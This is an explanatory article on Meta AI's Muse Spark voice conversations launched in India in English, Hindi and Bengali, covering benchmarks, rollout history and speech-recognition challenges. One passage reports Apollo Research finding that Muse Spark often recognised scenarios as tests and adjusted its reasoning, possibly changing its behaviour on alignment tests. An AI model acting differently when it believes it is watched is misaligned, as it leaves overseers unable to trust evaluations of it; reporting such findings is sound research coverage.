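# Meta AI's Muse Spark voice conversations in India: the May 2026 launch in English, Hindi and Bengali

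## What Meta AI and Muse Spark are

Meta AI is the conversational assistant of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. People type or speak a request, and it returns text, speech or a generated picture. In May 2026 Meta introduced spoken conversations with the assistant in India, in English, Hindi and Bengali. They run on Muse Spark, a language model that Meta had released the month before. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and Meta AI uses one to compose its answers. Until April 2026 the assistant ran on Meta's older Llama models.

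Muse Spark is easily confused with Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026 that carries out multi-step tasks such as booking flights. Muse is a separate product from Meta AI. Indians could not use it in October, although Kapoor (2026) reported that month in *Meta Muse not available in India* that its icon had appeared on Instagram for some users there.

### The app and the assistant inside WhatsApp

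Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, where it appears in places like search bars and group chats. Meta launched a separate Meta AI app in April 2025, with voice conversations as its main selling point (Meta, 2025). The app is linked to the website meta.ai, so users can start a chat on one and continue it on the other. It is also the companion app for the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which include the assistant.

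The distinction matters because new features reach the two at different times. When Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, it powered only the standalone app and meta.ai. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta promised to bring the model to WhatsApp and its other apps within weeks. On 12 May, Meta updated the post to say that Muse Spark was starting to reach WhatsApp and that the new voice conversations were a feature of the Meta AI app. Going by that update, someone in Kolkata who uses Meta AI only through WhatsApp could be getting answers from Muse Spark but still need to install the Meta AI app for the new voice conversations. Installing it may not be enough, because Meta's help page for the app warns that some features may not yet be available in a user's area.

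### Muse Spark

Muse Spark is the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta set up in 2025 after its previous model, Llama 4, was poorly received. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise some of the published scores. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and made that company's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and head of the new unit, which offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

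The unit spent nine months rebuilding the way Meta trains models. Meta calls the result "small and fast by design" and says that larger models will follow. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta did not disclose the model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Meta did publish efficiency results in a technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). Its researchers trained a series of small models with the new methods, fitted a curve relating computation to performance, and compared how much computation each method needs to reach a given level of performance. The new methods needed less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 4 Maverick, the previous model, had used.

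Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which means it can work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. Meta's training rewarded correct answers and penalised long reasoning, which can keep users waiting for a reply. On some mathematics problems, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned under the penalty to solve them with far fewer tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, in independent testing, the model produced 58 million output tokens on the benchmarking firm's main set of tests, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

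Users can choose between Instant mode, which answers everyday questions quickly, and Thinking mode, which takes longer to reason through complex ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Meta’s new model is Muse Spark*, tried both on launch day with a favourite test, asking the model to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. Instant mode produced a mangled bicycle, while Thinking mode got the shape right and gave the pelican a helmet. Meta also announced a slower Contemplating mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem in parallel. A Shopping mode helps users find products.

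The model takes images as well as text. In Meta's example, a user can photograph an airport snack shelf and ask which snacks have the most protein. The camera features announced in May build on this ability to interpret images.

Meta's earlier Llama models were open-weight, meaning anyone could download, run and modify them. Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary and offered outside programmers only a private preview for selected partners. In April 2026, most researchers therefore had to test the model's Hindi or Bengali through Meta's app or website, with any hidden instructions Meta had added. The restriction applies to the April model but not the whole family, because Meta released the weights of a later version in October, as announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

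### Scores at launch, April 2026

The results published with the model were strong on health questions and images but weaker on programming and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis and *Life After Llama*.

| Test | What it covers | Muse Spark | Rivals | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 42.8% | GPT-5.4: 40.1% | Meta itself |
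| CharXiv Reasoning | Questions about charts and figures | 86.4% | GPT-5.4: 82.8%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 80.2% | Meta itself |
| MMMU-Pro | Problems with images, across many subjects | 80.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 82.4% | Independent firm |
| Coding Index | Average of several programming tests | 47 | GPT-5.4: 57; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 56 | Independent firm |
| GDPval-AA | Work tasks done as an agent | 1427 | GPT-5.4: 1676; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1320 | Independent firm |

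After the Llama 4 affair, it matters who ran each test. The independent firm's results support the claim about images, ranking Muse Spark second among all the models it had tested for vision. The health result comes from a test Meta ran itself. Meta says more than 1,000 physicians helped it prepare health training data, which makes a good score plausible, but the winning score was well under half the marks available.

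Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* reports the better of two scores for each rival model, the rival's published score or Meta's own measurement, which is a fairly generous rule. Meta also set every model to its highest reasoning effort. Someone who expects a quick spoken reply is presumably not getting that setting, so the published scores are probably closer to an upper limit than to the performance a caller gets. None of the tests in the document involves speech, and the only human language it names besides English is Chinese. Muse Spark's launch scores therefore offer no direct evidence about spoken Hindi or Bengali.

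Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception and similar problems, examined a version of Muse Spark from shortly before launch and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Muse Spark often identified a scenario as a test and reasoned that it should therefore behave honestly. Meta investigated and found early signs that this awareness might change the model's behaviour on a small share of alignment tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold back the release.

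All these numbers are out of date. Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its overall index in April, close behind the leaders and far above Llama 4 Maverick's 18. Three months later, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the same April model at 43. The firm had probably changed the index, since GPT-5.4 also fell from 57 to 51 over the same period. Meta had also released a fourth version of Muse Spark by September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

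### How a spoken assistant works

Developers usually build a spoken assistant from several programs that run in sequence. Suppose someone asks aloud whether tonight's train to Howrah is running late. Speech recognition first turns the sound from the microphone into text, and the system must also detect whether the speaker has finished or is only pausing. The language model then receives the transcript and the earlier part of the conversation.

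The model's training ended well before tonight, so it needs a web search to answer. When Willison asked Meta AI at launch to list its tools, it listed 16. One ran a web search, another opened a page from the results, and a third looked for matching text on that page. The model uses the retrieved text to write a reply, and speech synthesis, the last program in the sequence, turns the reply into audio.

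This arrangement lets engineers improve one part without touching the others, and any tool that works in a typed chat also works in a spoken one. But each program adds delay, and the transcript loses most of what a tone of voice conveys. Errors also pass from one program to the next. If the recogniser gets the name of the station wrong, the model searches for the wrong train and the user hears a fluent but wrong answer.

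Full-duplex voice systems can listen and speak at the same time, which is meant to make talking to them more like human conversation. SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces standalone AI app for personalized assistance* (2025) compares full-duplex speech to a phone call, in which either party can interrupt, as opposed to asking a question and waiting for the whole answer before asking another.

Meta included a full-duplex demo in the first version of its app in 2025, for users in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta had also trained the demo on conversational dialogue so that it generated voice directly, instead of writing a reply for a synthesiser to read out. According to Meta's help page, it added pauses and filler words to mimic natural speech. It had no access to the web or to real-time information, so it could not answer a question like the one about tonight's train. Meta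 also warns on that page that image generation and remembered details about the user might not work while the demo was on.

An assistant that lets people interrupt is not necessarily full-duplex in this stronger sense. A conventional series of programs can keep the microphone open during playback and stop the audio when it detects a voice. In the May 2026 update to its launch post, Meta promised that users could interrupt the assistant and that it could generate images and bring up maps mid-conversation, but did not name the method behind any of these features.

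Descriptions of Muse Spark disagree about which inputs the model accepts. Artificial Analysis lists text and images, while *Life After Llama* adds speech. The difference matters for Indian users because, if Muse Spark takes only text and images, a separate recogniser has to transcribe their Hindi or Bengali first, and any errors in the transcript carry over to the model.

### Code-switching

Everyday Indian speech makes recognition harder still, because many people mix languages as they talk. Linguists call this code-switching: moving between languages within a conversation or within a single sentence. Here is a sentence of the second sort:

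*Mujhe kal ki flight ka status check karna hai.* ("I need to check the status of tomorrow's flight.")

The grammar and word order are Hindi. "Flight", "status" and "check" are English, and the verb combines "check" with *karna*, Hindi for "to do". This mixture of Hindi and English is common enough to have a name, Hinglish. A recogniser that picks one language and transcribes everything in it will have trouble with this sentence whichever language it picks. Even if every word is recognised correctly, "flight" could be written in the Latin alphabet or in Devanagari, the script of Hindi.

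Switching languages between sentences, with one question in English and the next in Bengali, gives the software longer stretches of a single language to work from than switching within a sentence. Meta says users of the May feature can "swap languages", which could mean either. The company was more specific in September 2026 about Muse Voice Transcribe, a separate speech recognition model, which 9to5Mac describes as handling both.

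## Meta AI in India before Muse Spark, June 2024 to April 2026

Meta AI launched in India in June 2024 as a text assistant in English, and support for typed Hindi followed a month later. Meta didn't clearly offer Indians a way to talk to the assistant until nearly a year after the launch, when it did so through smart glasses.

### The English launch and typed Hindi

Meta had started testing the assistant with some Indian WhatsApp users in April 2024. According to WABetaInfo's *Meta starts limited testing of Meta AI on WhatsApp in different countries*, these users had a Meta AI button in the app's top bar, while testers in certain other countries used the search bar. India's general election then delayed the full launch, according to Candid.Technology's *Llama-3 powered Meta AI launches in India after delays*. Thirteen other countries, including Pakistan and Nigeria, got the assistant first.

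Meta AI launched in India on 24 June 2024, the day Telangana Today published *Meta AI launches in India on WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram* (2024). Meta offered the assistant, which used its Llama 3 model, free in WhatsApp, Facebook, Messenger and Instagram and on meta.ai. People could ask it for restaurants with vegan options in a group chat, ask about a post in their Facebook feed, or create an image by starting a request with "imagine". It worked only in English, which most Indians do not speak. Days earlier, Google had announced that its Gemini app would support nine Indian languages.

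On 23 July 2024 Meta added seven new languages to Meta AI, by its own count (Meta, 2024). It counted Hindi twice, once in Devanagari and once as "Hindi-Romanized Script", meaning Hindi in the Latin alphabet. The second entry matters because many Indians type Hindi on their phones in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. The word for "not" appears as *nahi*, *nahin* and *nai*, and the assistant has to treat all three as the same word.

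In the same update, Meta began letting people create AI images directly inside posts, stories and comments. Hindi users did not get this feature at first because it was available only where the assistant worked in English, with other languages to follow. Meta also gave users on WhatsApp and meta.ai the option to use a larger Llama model for mathematics and programming.

In October 2024 Meta announced five more languages, none of them Indian: Tagalog, Arabic, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. A copy of Meta's availability page from March 2026 shows the list unchanged since then, with Hindi as the only Indian language for typed chats. Meta had not yet listed Bengali even for text, though it would offer it for speech in May 2026. The assistant may well have answered typed Bengali anyway, since language models learn many languages from their training text, but Meta did not promise this.

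### Voice on the phone, mostly elsewhere

Meta first brought speech to Meta AI on WhatsApp in September 2024. WhatsApp (2024) announced that people could press a waveform button, ask Meta AI a question and hear the answer, with a choice of voices that would include celebrities. The company did not name the countries where the feature was available. WABetaInfo's *Mark Zuckerberg announced new features and enhancements for Meta AI on WhatsApp* reported that some users in select countries had it and that more would get it over the following weeks. Some users in India could have been among them, but there is no evidence that they were.

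When the standalone Meta AI app launched in April 2025, Indians could download it but could use only its text features, according to *Meta launches new AI app with Voice chat and Social Feed* (Nigam, 2025).

Meta restricted both of the app's voice modes, the ordinary one and the experimental full-duplex demo, to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ordinary mode was the more useful of the two because people could create and edit images by speaking, and could set the app to start in voice by default. Users in India had the typed version of the assistant, now running on Llama 4, and the Discover feed, where people share their prompts for others to copy.

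Meta gave no reason for choosing those four countries. English is the main language in all of them, which made them an easy place to start, but language alone does not explain why Meta left out India, where it had offered the assistant in typed English for ten months. One guess is that Indian accents needed more work, and another is that Meta wanted a smaller trial first.

### Glasses first

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses went on sale in India on 19 May 2025, three weeks after the app, starting at 29,900 rupees. Meta (2025) told buyers that they could say "Hey Meta" and ask about a historic site in Mumbai or what to cook with the ingredients in front of them. They could also send messages and make calls by voice. This is the earliest date on which Meta clearly offered spoken Meta AI to people in India.

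In *Ray-Ban Meta glasses are now available in India, Mexico*, UploadVR put the price close to the average Indian salary (presumably monthly) and judged that the vast majority of Indians were unlikely to buy smart glasses any time soon. The glasses could translate live conversations only between English, French, Italian and Spanish, so they could not help a Hindi speaker talk with a Tamil speaker.

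Indian owners also had fewer features than American owners. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) show that Live AI, in which the assistant watches through the camera and talks with the wearer in real time, started rolling out that same month only in the United States and Canada. In March 2026, Meta let wearers in those two countries, but not in India, interrupt the assistant and carry on a conversation without repeating "Hey Meta".

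### Hindi, and who supplied it

Reports in September 2025 suggested that Meta wanted better Hindi from its chatbots. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Recruiting US Employees To Build AI Chatbots In Hindi* (2025) relays a Business Insider report that Meta was hiring contractors in the United States at up to $55 an hour, through the staffing firms Crystal Equation and Aquent Talent. Indonesia and Mexico were also target markets. The contractors were to develop chatbot characters, which people talk to for their personality and which are different from the Meta AI assistant. Entrepreneur India's *Meta's Latest India Push* connects the hiring to the importance of local nuance in chatbots.

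The job listings suggest that Meta did not expect its models to produce convincing Hindi characters without help from people who know the language. They don't show whether the contractors' work ever reached Meta AI, and written characters provide no evidence about speech recognition.

Meta added spoken Hindi the next month, October 2025, again on the glasses. Owners could choose Hindi in the settings of the Meta AI app, then talk to the glasses in Hindi to ask questions, take photos and videos, answer calls and texts, and control music.

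Meta credited the update partly to "tools from Sarvam", an Indian company that develops language models. In a post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sarvam Partners with Meta to Bring Indic Voices to AI Glasses*, Sarvam described the partnership as bringing "Indic voices" to the glasses, "starting with full Hindi support". The article attributes the update to Sarvam's language models, which is more specific than Meta's "tools".

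Neither company specified whether Sarvam's software recognised the words, composed the answers or spoke them. "Voices" may mean that it spoke them, but the word is marketing language and weak evidence of how the system worked. If Sarvam's software recognised the Hindi, the glasses' performance is a poor guide to how well Meta's own systems would understand the language in May 2026.

Meta AI added Telugu and Kannada on 17 December 2025, according to Republic World's *Meta AI Speaks Telugu and Kannada on Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2025). Both languages worked on the Ray-Ban and Oakley HSTN glasses. The Hans India's *Meta AI now available in Telugu and Kannada on Ray-Ban Meta glasses* describes much the same functions as in Hindi, such as asking questions and answering calls.

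Bengali support on Meta's glasses was more limited. On a help page last updated in about March 2026, Meta lists Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Punjabi among "additional languages" that unnamed partners provide. The glasses need a Wi-Fi connection to use these languages. Calling, messaging and sharing may not work, the wearer may be unable to choose a voice, and questions about the surroundings may take longer to answer. Meta does not say on that page which countries have these languages. Indian owners could probably speak Bengali to their glasses some weeks before the May launch, but this is an inference, based on how odd it would be to offer Punjabi and Malayalam and leave out India.

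### Did the app have voice in India?

On 15 October 2025 the Bollywood actress Deepika Padukone announced on Instagram that people in India, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand could chat with Meta AI in English in her voice. *Deepika Padukone Becomes First Indian Celebrity To Lend Her Voice* (Iqbal, 2025) quotes the post. *Deepika Padukone becomes the voice of Meta AI across six countries* (Manifest Media, 2025) reported the next day that the assistant was "now live" in all six.

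The voice is a synthetic copy that speaks Indian English. Choosing it changes how the answers sound but not which languages the assistant understands, so it does not help users who want to speak Hindi.

Meta's announcement suggested that English speakers in India could hold voice conversations in the app, because it said people could talk to the assistant on their glasses "as well as the Meta AI app". But Meta's availability page, as stored five months later, lists voice conversations in English for five countries, which are the six announced for Padukone's voice without India.

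A likely explanation is that Meta had not updated the page, since it has left out Indian launches elsewhere. In its release notes for the glasses, Meta listed German and Dutch as new languages for operating them, but never Hindi, Telugu or Kannada, all of which it launched. India's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that Indians lacked a feature.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Meta's October announcement promised a choice of voices "as this feature becomes available", which suggests a gradual release. By December Meta (2025) had dropped the qualification and wrote that people "can now interact with" Padukone's voice, but that announcement was about the second-generation glasses and did not mention the app. Second, both of Meta's statements may have been true. "Voice conversations" might have meant the fuller feature, while India had a simpler one in which the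 app listened to a question and read out a reply. Meta never drew that distinction in public, so this seems less likely than that the page was out of date.

At least some Indians could probably speak English to the Meta AI app from late 2025, but nothing indicates that they could speak Hindi or Bengali to it. The table shows what was possible before May 2026 and how strong the evidence is.

| Where | Spoken language | From | What an Indian user could do | Evidence |
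|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | English | May 2025 | Ask questions, including about things in view; call and message | Firm |
| Glasses | Hindi | October 2025 | Ask questions, take photos, answer calls and texts, control media | Firm |
| Glasses | Telugu, Kannada | December 2025 | Much the same as in Hindi | Firm |
| Glasses | Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam, Punjabi | About March 2026 | Ask questions over Wi-Fi, with fewer functions | Probable; Meta names no countries |
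| Meta AI app | English | October 2025 or later | Talk to the assistant and hear it reply | Probable; Meta's pages conflict |
| Meta AI app | Hindi, Bengali | Not before May 2026 | Type in Hindi; Bengali not on Meta's list | No sign of speech in either |
| WhatsApp | English, if any | Unknown | Possibly press a button and talk | Weak; WhatsApp names no countries |

Hindi speakers with ordinary phones could therefore type to Meta AI in either script, but Meta had not announced a Hindi voice feature for those phones.

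### Wang's speech in Delhi

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, spoke at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026), he announced that Meta would release new models that year, "with the first coming in the next couple of months", and integrate them deeply into its products. He also said he wanted AI to suit challenges "unique to India" and serve people whatever language they spoke, rather than be "one-size-fits-all".

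People Matters' *Locally designed AI key to inclusive growth, says Meta AI chief* combined these two passages and reported that the new models would have a strong focus on local needs in India and across the Global South. In the speech, Wang gave a timetable for the models but only expressed a wish about localisation, and tied that wish to cooperation between governments and companies. He did not promise that the first model would be good at Hindi or Bengali, or mention a date for voice in either language.

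Wang's remarks about Indian languages concerned other work. He said Meta was providing datasets in ten major Indian languages through a government platform, AIKosh (transcribed as "AI Coach"), so that other developers could build models with them. Meta had also released its Omnilingual models, which recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages and can adapt to a new one from a few audio samples. Wang thought real-time spoken translation between all the world's languages was possible within a few years, and pictured it running on glasses.

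The Omnilingual models are the most relevant item because they show that Meta had its own research on recognising a wide range of languages. But Wang did not say that Meta AI used them, and a model that covers 1,600 languages can be much better at some than at others. Meta kept to the timetable, releasing Muse Spark seven weeks after the speech.

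## The launch of 12 and 13 May 2026: what India was given and what it was promised

On 12 May 2026 Meta announced voice conversations, Live AI and new shopping features in a single update to its April post about Muse Spark. India probably got only the voice conversations that week. According to three accounts of the Indian launch, Live AI and shopping would arrive later in the year, but a fourth describes all the features as already available.

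Meta published the update at 7 a.m. Pacific time, or 7:30 p.m. in India, so most Indian coverage presumably dates from 13 May or later. The update did not mention India, Hindi or Bengali. The only countries it named were the United States and Canada, where Muse Spark would reach the Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta glasses over the next few weeks. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens, would get it in the summer.

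Meta said users could "now" search Facebook Marketplace in the phone app's shopping mode, but it said it was "bringing" Live AI to the app, which leaves open whether anyone had it that day. Android Central's *Meta's Muse Spark arrives on AI Glasses Gen 1* describes the mobile update as rolling out that week. Meta also promised faster voice responses but did not say how much faster.

Meta was still testing two smaller features. Side chat let a member of a group chat tap the Meta AI icon and get a private answer based on the group's discussion. The other feature let people on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, call on the assistant by typing @meta.ai in a post or reply.

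### Voice conversations

To start a voice conversation, the user opens the Meta AI app and taps the voice button before sending a typed prompt. The app needs permission to use the microphone. The conversation lasts until the user taps End or says something like "Hang up" or "I'm done". It can continue in the background while the user opens another app, and the phone shows that the microphone is in use. Meta describes voice chat in its instructions for the app but not in those for the meta.ai website.

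Being able to interrupt matters more in speech than in text because a listener can't skim a long answer. Suppose the assistant is listing five places to eat biryani in Kolkata, and after the second the user cuts in with "Is that one open now?" The app has to stop talking, and the model has to identify "that one" as the second restaurant.

A system that writes its answer before reading it out may have finished all five entries when the user has heard only two. If the software keeps the whole list in its record of the conversation, the model may behave as if the user had heard all five. Developers can avoid this by cutting the record at the point where the audio stopped.

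A change of topic creates a similar problem. If the user next asks how long it takes to get to Howrah, they could mean from the restaurant or from home. The model has to decide how much of the earlier conversation still applies, and a sensible assistant would sometimes ask the user.

Indian coverage also mentions human-like pauses, but it isn't clear whether the user or the assistant is pausing. The Bridge Chronicle's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark AI Assistant With Multilingual Voice Interaction Features* says users can speak casually and pause, which would mean that the app waits while someone searches for a word. The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India* attributes the pauses to the conversation in general, so they could equally be hesitations in the assistant's synthetic voice. Waiting for the user would be much more useful, because an app that treats every pause as the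 end of a question will often answer half a question. Hesitations in the assistant's voice would only change how it sounds.

Lakshmi reports in *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps* that people in India can speak English, Hindi or Bengali and switch between them mid-chat. If so, they don't have to choose a language in the settings first, which owners of Meta's glasses had to do when Hindi was added in 2025.

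While the user talks, the assistant can generate an image or show maps and Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, on screen. Meta's App Store listing promises that suggestions for places to eat or visit will draw on reviews, posts and current trends, and include ratings and photos. Meta also warns there that some features work only in selected countries and languages, so these suggestions may not work in Bengali as they do in English.

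### Live AI

Live AI adds the phone's camera to a voice conversation. The user taps a button to start sharing the camera, asks about whatever is in view, and taps again to stop. Meta's examples in May were a landmark the user passes and a job around the house.

The feature came from Meta's glasses, and Meta has described that version in more detail. According to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*, the wearer says "Hey Meta, start live AI" and can then talk without repeating "Hey Meta". The camera and microphone stay on throughout the session, which Meta says makes the answers faster and ties them to what the wearer is seeing. The wearer can interrupt by saying "Stop" or asking another question. Pausing the session turns off the camera and microphone, and the assistant can still refer to the earlier conversation when the wearer resumes.

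That memory is the main difference from sending a photo. In Meta's sample questions, a user asks whether a landmark dates from the same time as the previous one, and how much salt the assistant recommended for a stew. The assistant can answer these only if it remembers what came earlier in the conversation. With separate photos in separate chats, the user would have to supply the background each time.

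Meta's help page also describes a simpler method, in which a user takes or uploads a picture in the app, then types or speaks a question about it. None of the Indian coverage mentions this function, but Indians could probably use it in May because it is older and more basic than Live AI. It would work nearly as well as live video for identifying a building. Live video would be much more convenient for help with a leaking tap, where the user may need to move the camera and try things.

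Live AI may well not work in Hindi or Bengali when it launches in India. Meta lists it as available only in English on its glasses, and says it may not work there in languages supplied by partners, which include Bengali. The phone app could have different limits, but none of the reports that Live AI is due in India later in 2026 mentions a language, and English would be the easiest one for Meta to start with.

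### Shopping mode

Shopping is one of the modes in the app's menu, alongside Instant and Thinking. The user taps the name of the current mode, selects Shopping and either describes the item or provides a photo. Meta launched the mode in April, starting in the United States, to suggest clothes, furniture and presents.

In May Meta expanded shopping mode to include listings from Facebook Marketplace, where people sell things to others nearby. If someone in Pune wants a desk for under 5,000 rupees, shopping mode is meant to show second-hand desks from Marketplace alongside desks from across the internet, with a map of where each one is. The user can then narrow the results by price, style or distance.

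A user can also type @ and the name of a brand or creator to scroll through a grid of products from their public content. The user sees what one seller or promoter has chosen to post, so this is more like browsing than comparing products.

Meta says it bases the results partly on the user's interests, including the creators they follow and the brands they like, so two people who ask for the same kind of kurta may see different ones. This is helpful for someone who wants ideas but less so for someone who wants the cheapest option, because the selection may favour brands that are active on Meta's platforms.

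Meta's May update described searching for, comparing and browsing products in the Meta AI app, but not paying for them. The Mainstream reports that people can buy products directly in the app. It may have taken "shopping" to include checkout, since Marketplace buyers normally contact the seller and web listings lead to a shop.

### What worked in India in mid-May

The Mainstream reports that Indians could use only voice conversations at launch, and only in the standalone Meta AI app. It cites Meta as saying that Live AI and shopping would come later in the year. The Bridge Chronicle reports the same restriction but says only that the other features "are expected", without naming a source. Vocolife's *Meta AI India*, an AI-generated summary of a Deccan Herald article, also says that voice was available immediately and that the rest would follow later in the year. Such a summary is weak evidence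 by itself because AI can introduce mistakes, but this one agrees with both news reports about all three features.

The three accounts probably share a source. All of them mention pauses and cricket scores, which do not appear in Meta's global update, and they present the features in much the same order. Meta may have given Indian journalists a separate statement, or some outlets may have followed others. Either way, their agreement is not independent confirmation, and none of them describes anyone trying the features on a phone in India.

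Even so, the claim that only voice worked is credible. A delay makes a product launch look worse, so neither Meta nor a journalist rewriting its announcement had an obvious reason to invent one. The claim also fits Meta's record in India, where the glasses and the Meta AI app both launched with fewer features than in the United States.

Lakshmi gives the opposite impression. The article's introduction says the Marketplace shopping tools are coming to India, and a question-and-answer section describes Live AI as available in the phone app, without restricting this to any country. But apart from the Indian languages, almost everything in the article matches Meta's global update, including the mentions of landmarks and home repairs. Lakshmi does not mention testing the features in India or cite a statement from Meta's Indian office. Most likely, Lakshmi applied a worldwide announcement to India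 without checking for exceptions.

The outlets that did report the restriction made it easy to miss. The Mainstream writes that the updated app "now supports Live AI", and only later explains that Indians don't have it yet. The Bridge Chronicle lists the camera feature and Marketplace shopping among the key features, but doesn't mention the restriction until its final paragraph. Someone who read only the list would expect to find both in the app.

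The evidence for Hindi and Bengali is weaker. Of the four accounts, only Lakshmi's names the languages, while the others mention switching between several. Hindi is easy to believe, because Meta AI had handled typed Hindi since 2024 and spoken Hindi on the glasses since 2025. Bengali is more surprising, because Meta had not listed it even for typed chats. Lakshmi's wording, "English, Hindi, or Bengali", is specific enough that it probably came from a source, perhaps an Indian version of Meta's announcement, but Lakshmi does not identify one.

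The accounts also leave some doubt about when Muse Spark itself reached India. The Mainstream and The Bridge Chronicle both present May as its Indian debut, after an April release in selected markets. But Meta wrote in April that its app and website would have the upgraded Instant and Thinking modes "everywhere they are available today", which should have included India. In the same passage, Meta promised to bring "these new modes and capabilities to more countries" over the coming weeks, which fits the Indian reports better. Some Indians may therefore have been typing to Muse Spark for a month before the launch, in which case the May update would have changed how they could talk to the assistant but not which model they were using.

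Meta wrote on 12 May that Muse Spark was starting to reach WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, but The Mainstream and The Bridge Chronicle describe this rollout as a plan for the near future. Both accounts can be right if Meta began in other countries. In that case, most people in India who used Meta AI on WhatsApp in mid-May were probably still getting answers from Llama.

| Feature | In India in mid-May 2026 | Evidence |
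|---|---|---|
| Voice conversations in the Meta AI app | Available | All four accounts |
| Spoken Hindi and Bengali in the app | Probably available | Only Lakshmi names the languages |
| Live AI in the app | Promised for later in 2026 | The Mainstream, The Bridge Chronicle and Vocolife; Lakshmi implies that it had arrived |
| Shopping mode with Marketplace | Promised for later in 2026 | The Mainstream, The Bridge Chronicle and Vocolife; Lakshmi has it coming to India with voice |
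| Muse Spark in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger | Probably not yet for most people | The Mainstream and The Bridge Chronicle call it a plan; Meta wrote that it was starting, without naming countries |
| Muse Spark on Meta's glasses | Probably not yet | Meta named only the United States and Canada |

### Asking for a cricket score

The Indian reports give news and cricket scores as examples of what people can ask about by voice. Questions about cricket scores are harder than they look, because the score can change with every ball.

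Suppose it is an evening in May, during the Indian Premier League, and someone asks the app:

*Kolkata ka score kya hai?* ("What's Kolkata's score?")

Once the software has recognized the words correctly, the model has to work out that "Kolkata" means the Kolkata Knight Riders, a cricket team, and that the user is asking about tonight's match. The match began after the model's training ended, so the model has to search the web.

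The search can go wrong even if the model understood the question. There may be more pages about Kolkata's previous match, which reporters have had days to write about, than about the one in progress. If the search tool returns a ten-minute-old copy of a live scorecard, the score is already out of date. Meta also promotes the assistant's use of public posts from Instagram, Facebook and Threads, and a fan's post about the score may be even older.

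Suppose the model finds a current page showing Kolkata at 187/4 after 18.2 overs, chasing a target of 206. The assistant replies in Hindi that they have scored 187 runs and lost four wickets. The user then asks in English, "How many do they need an over?"

The model has to connect "they" with the team from the Hindi question and, presumably, answer in English. It should also search again, because play has continued since the first answer. A model could easily skip the second search, since the conversation already contains a score.

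Even with the right score, a model can get the required run rate wrong. An over is six balls, and the digit after the point in 18.2 counts balls, not tenths of an over, so Kolkata have faced 18 overs and two balls. An innings in this kind of match lasts 20 overs, which leaves them ten balls to score 19 more runs, a rate of 11.4 an over. A model that treats 18.2 as an ordinary decimal finds 1.8 overs left and answers 10.6.

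A wrong score sounds as plausible as the right one. Anyone watching the match would notice the mistake, but people often ask for a score because they can't watch. Meta's glasses have had a separate cricket feature since October 2025. According to Meta (2025), wearers can name a team to follow and hear score updates and wicket alerts during the match. Naming a team at the start should at least avoid having to find the right match again for every question.

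### Answers about the news

The assistant can get questions about the news wrong in the same ways, and the errors are often harder to spot. After a state election, the chief minister can change within days, while most web pages still name the previous one. Questions about why something happened are even harder to answer, because the assistant has to choose between accounts and attribute each claim to the right source.

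Speech could make a wrong attribution harder to notice. A written answer can show links next to each claim, but reading every source aloud would be tedious, so a listener may have to look at the screen to learn where a claim came from. None of the four accounts of the Indian launch cites a test of how often Meta AI gets news questions right, but Meta warns that the assistant's responses may be inaccurate and that people should not use them to make important decisions.

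## How well machines follow spoken Hindi, Bengali and mixed speech

Meta does not appear to have published any figures on how accurately Meta AI recognises spoken Hindi or Bengali. Researchers who tested other companies' systems on Hindi found more mistakes on the English words that speakers mixed in. The gap was small for one system and very large for another. There is less evidence about Bengali.

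### Why this speech is hard to recognise

Developers train speech recognition systems on recordings paired with transcripts, and a system usually works best on speech that resembles its recordings. English has far more transcribed speech than any Indian language. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper on Meta's own open models for automatic speech recognition (ASR), describes remarkable progress for languages with plenty of data, while most of the world's 7,000 or more languages still have no support. Hindi and Bengali are in between, as many commercial systems cover them but with less training data than English.

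People counted as speakers of one language can also speak very differently. India's census counts people who speak Awadhi, Bagheli or Chhattisgarhi as Hindi speakers, but Meta lists all three separately in its open models, according to CIOL's *Meta’s Omnilingual ASR Covers 1,600 Languages, Including Rare Indian Dialects*. A system that works well for a newsreader in Delhi may do badly with a farmer in Rewa who mixes a lot of Bagheli into Hindi. Accents change English words too, so "school" becomes *iskool* in parts of north India.

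Bengali speakers also add Bengali endings to English words:

*Train-ta kokhon asbe?* ("When will the train come?")

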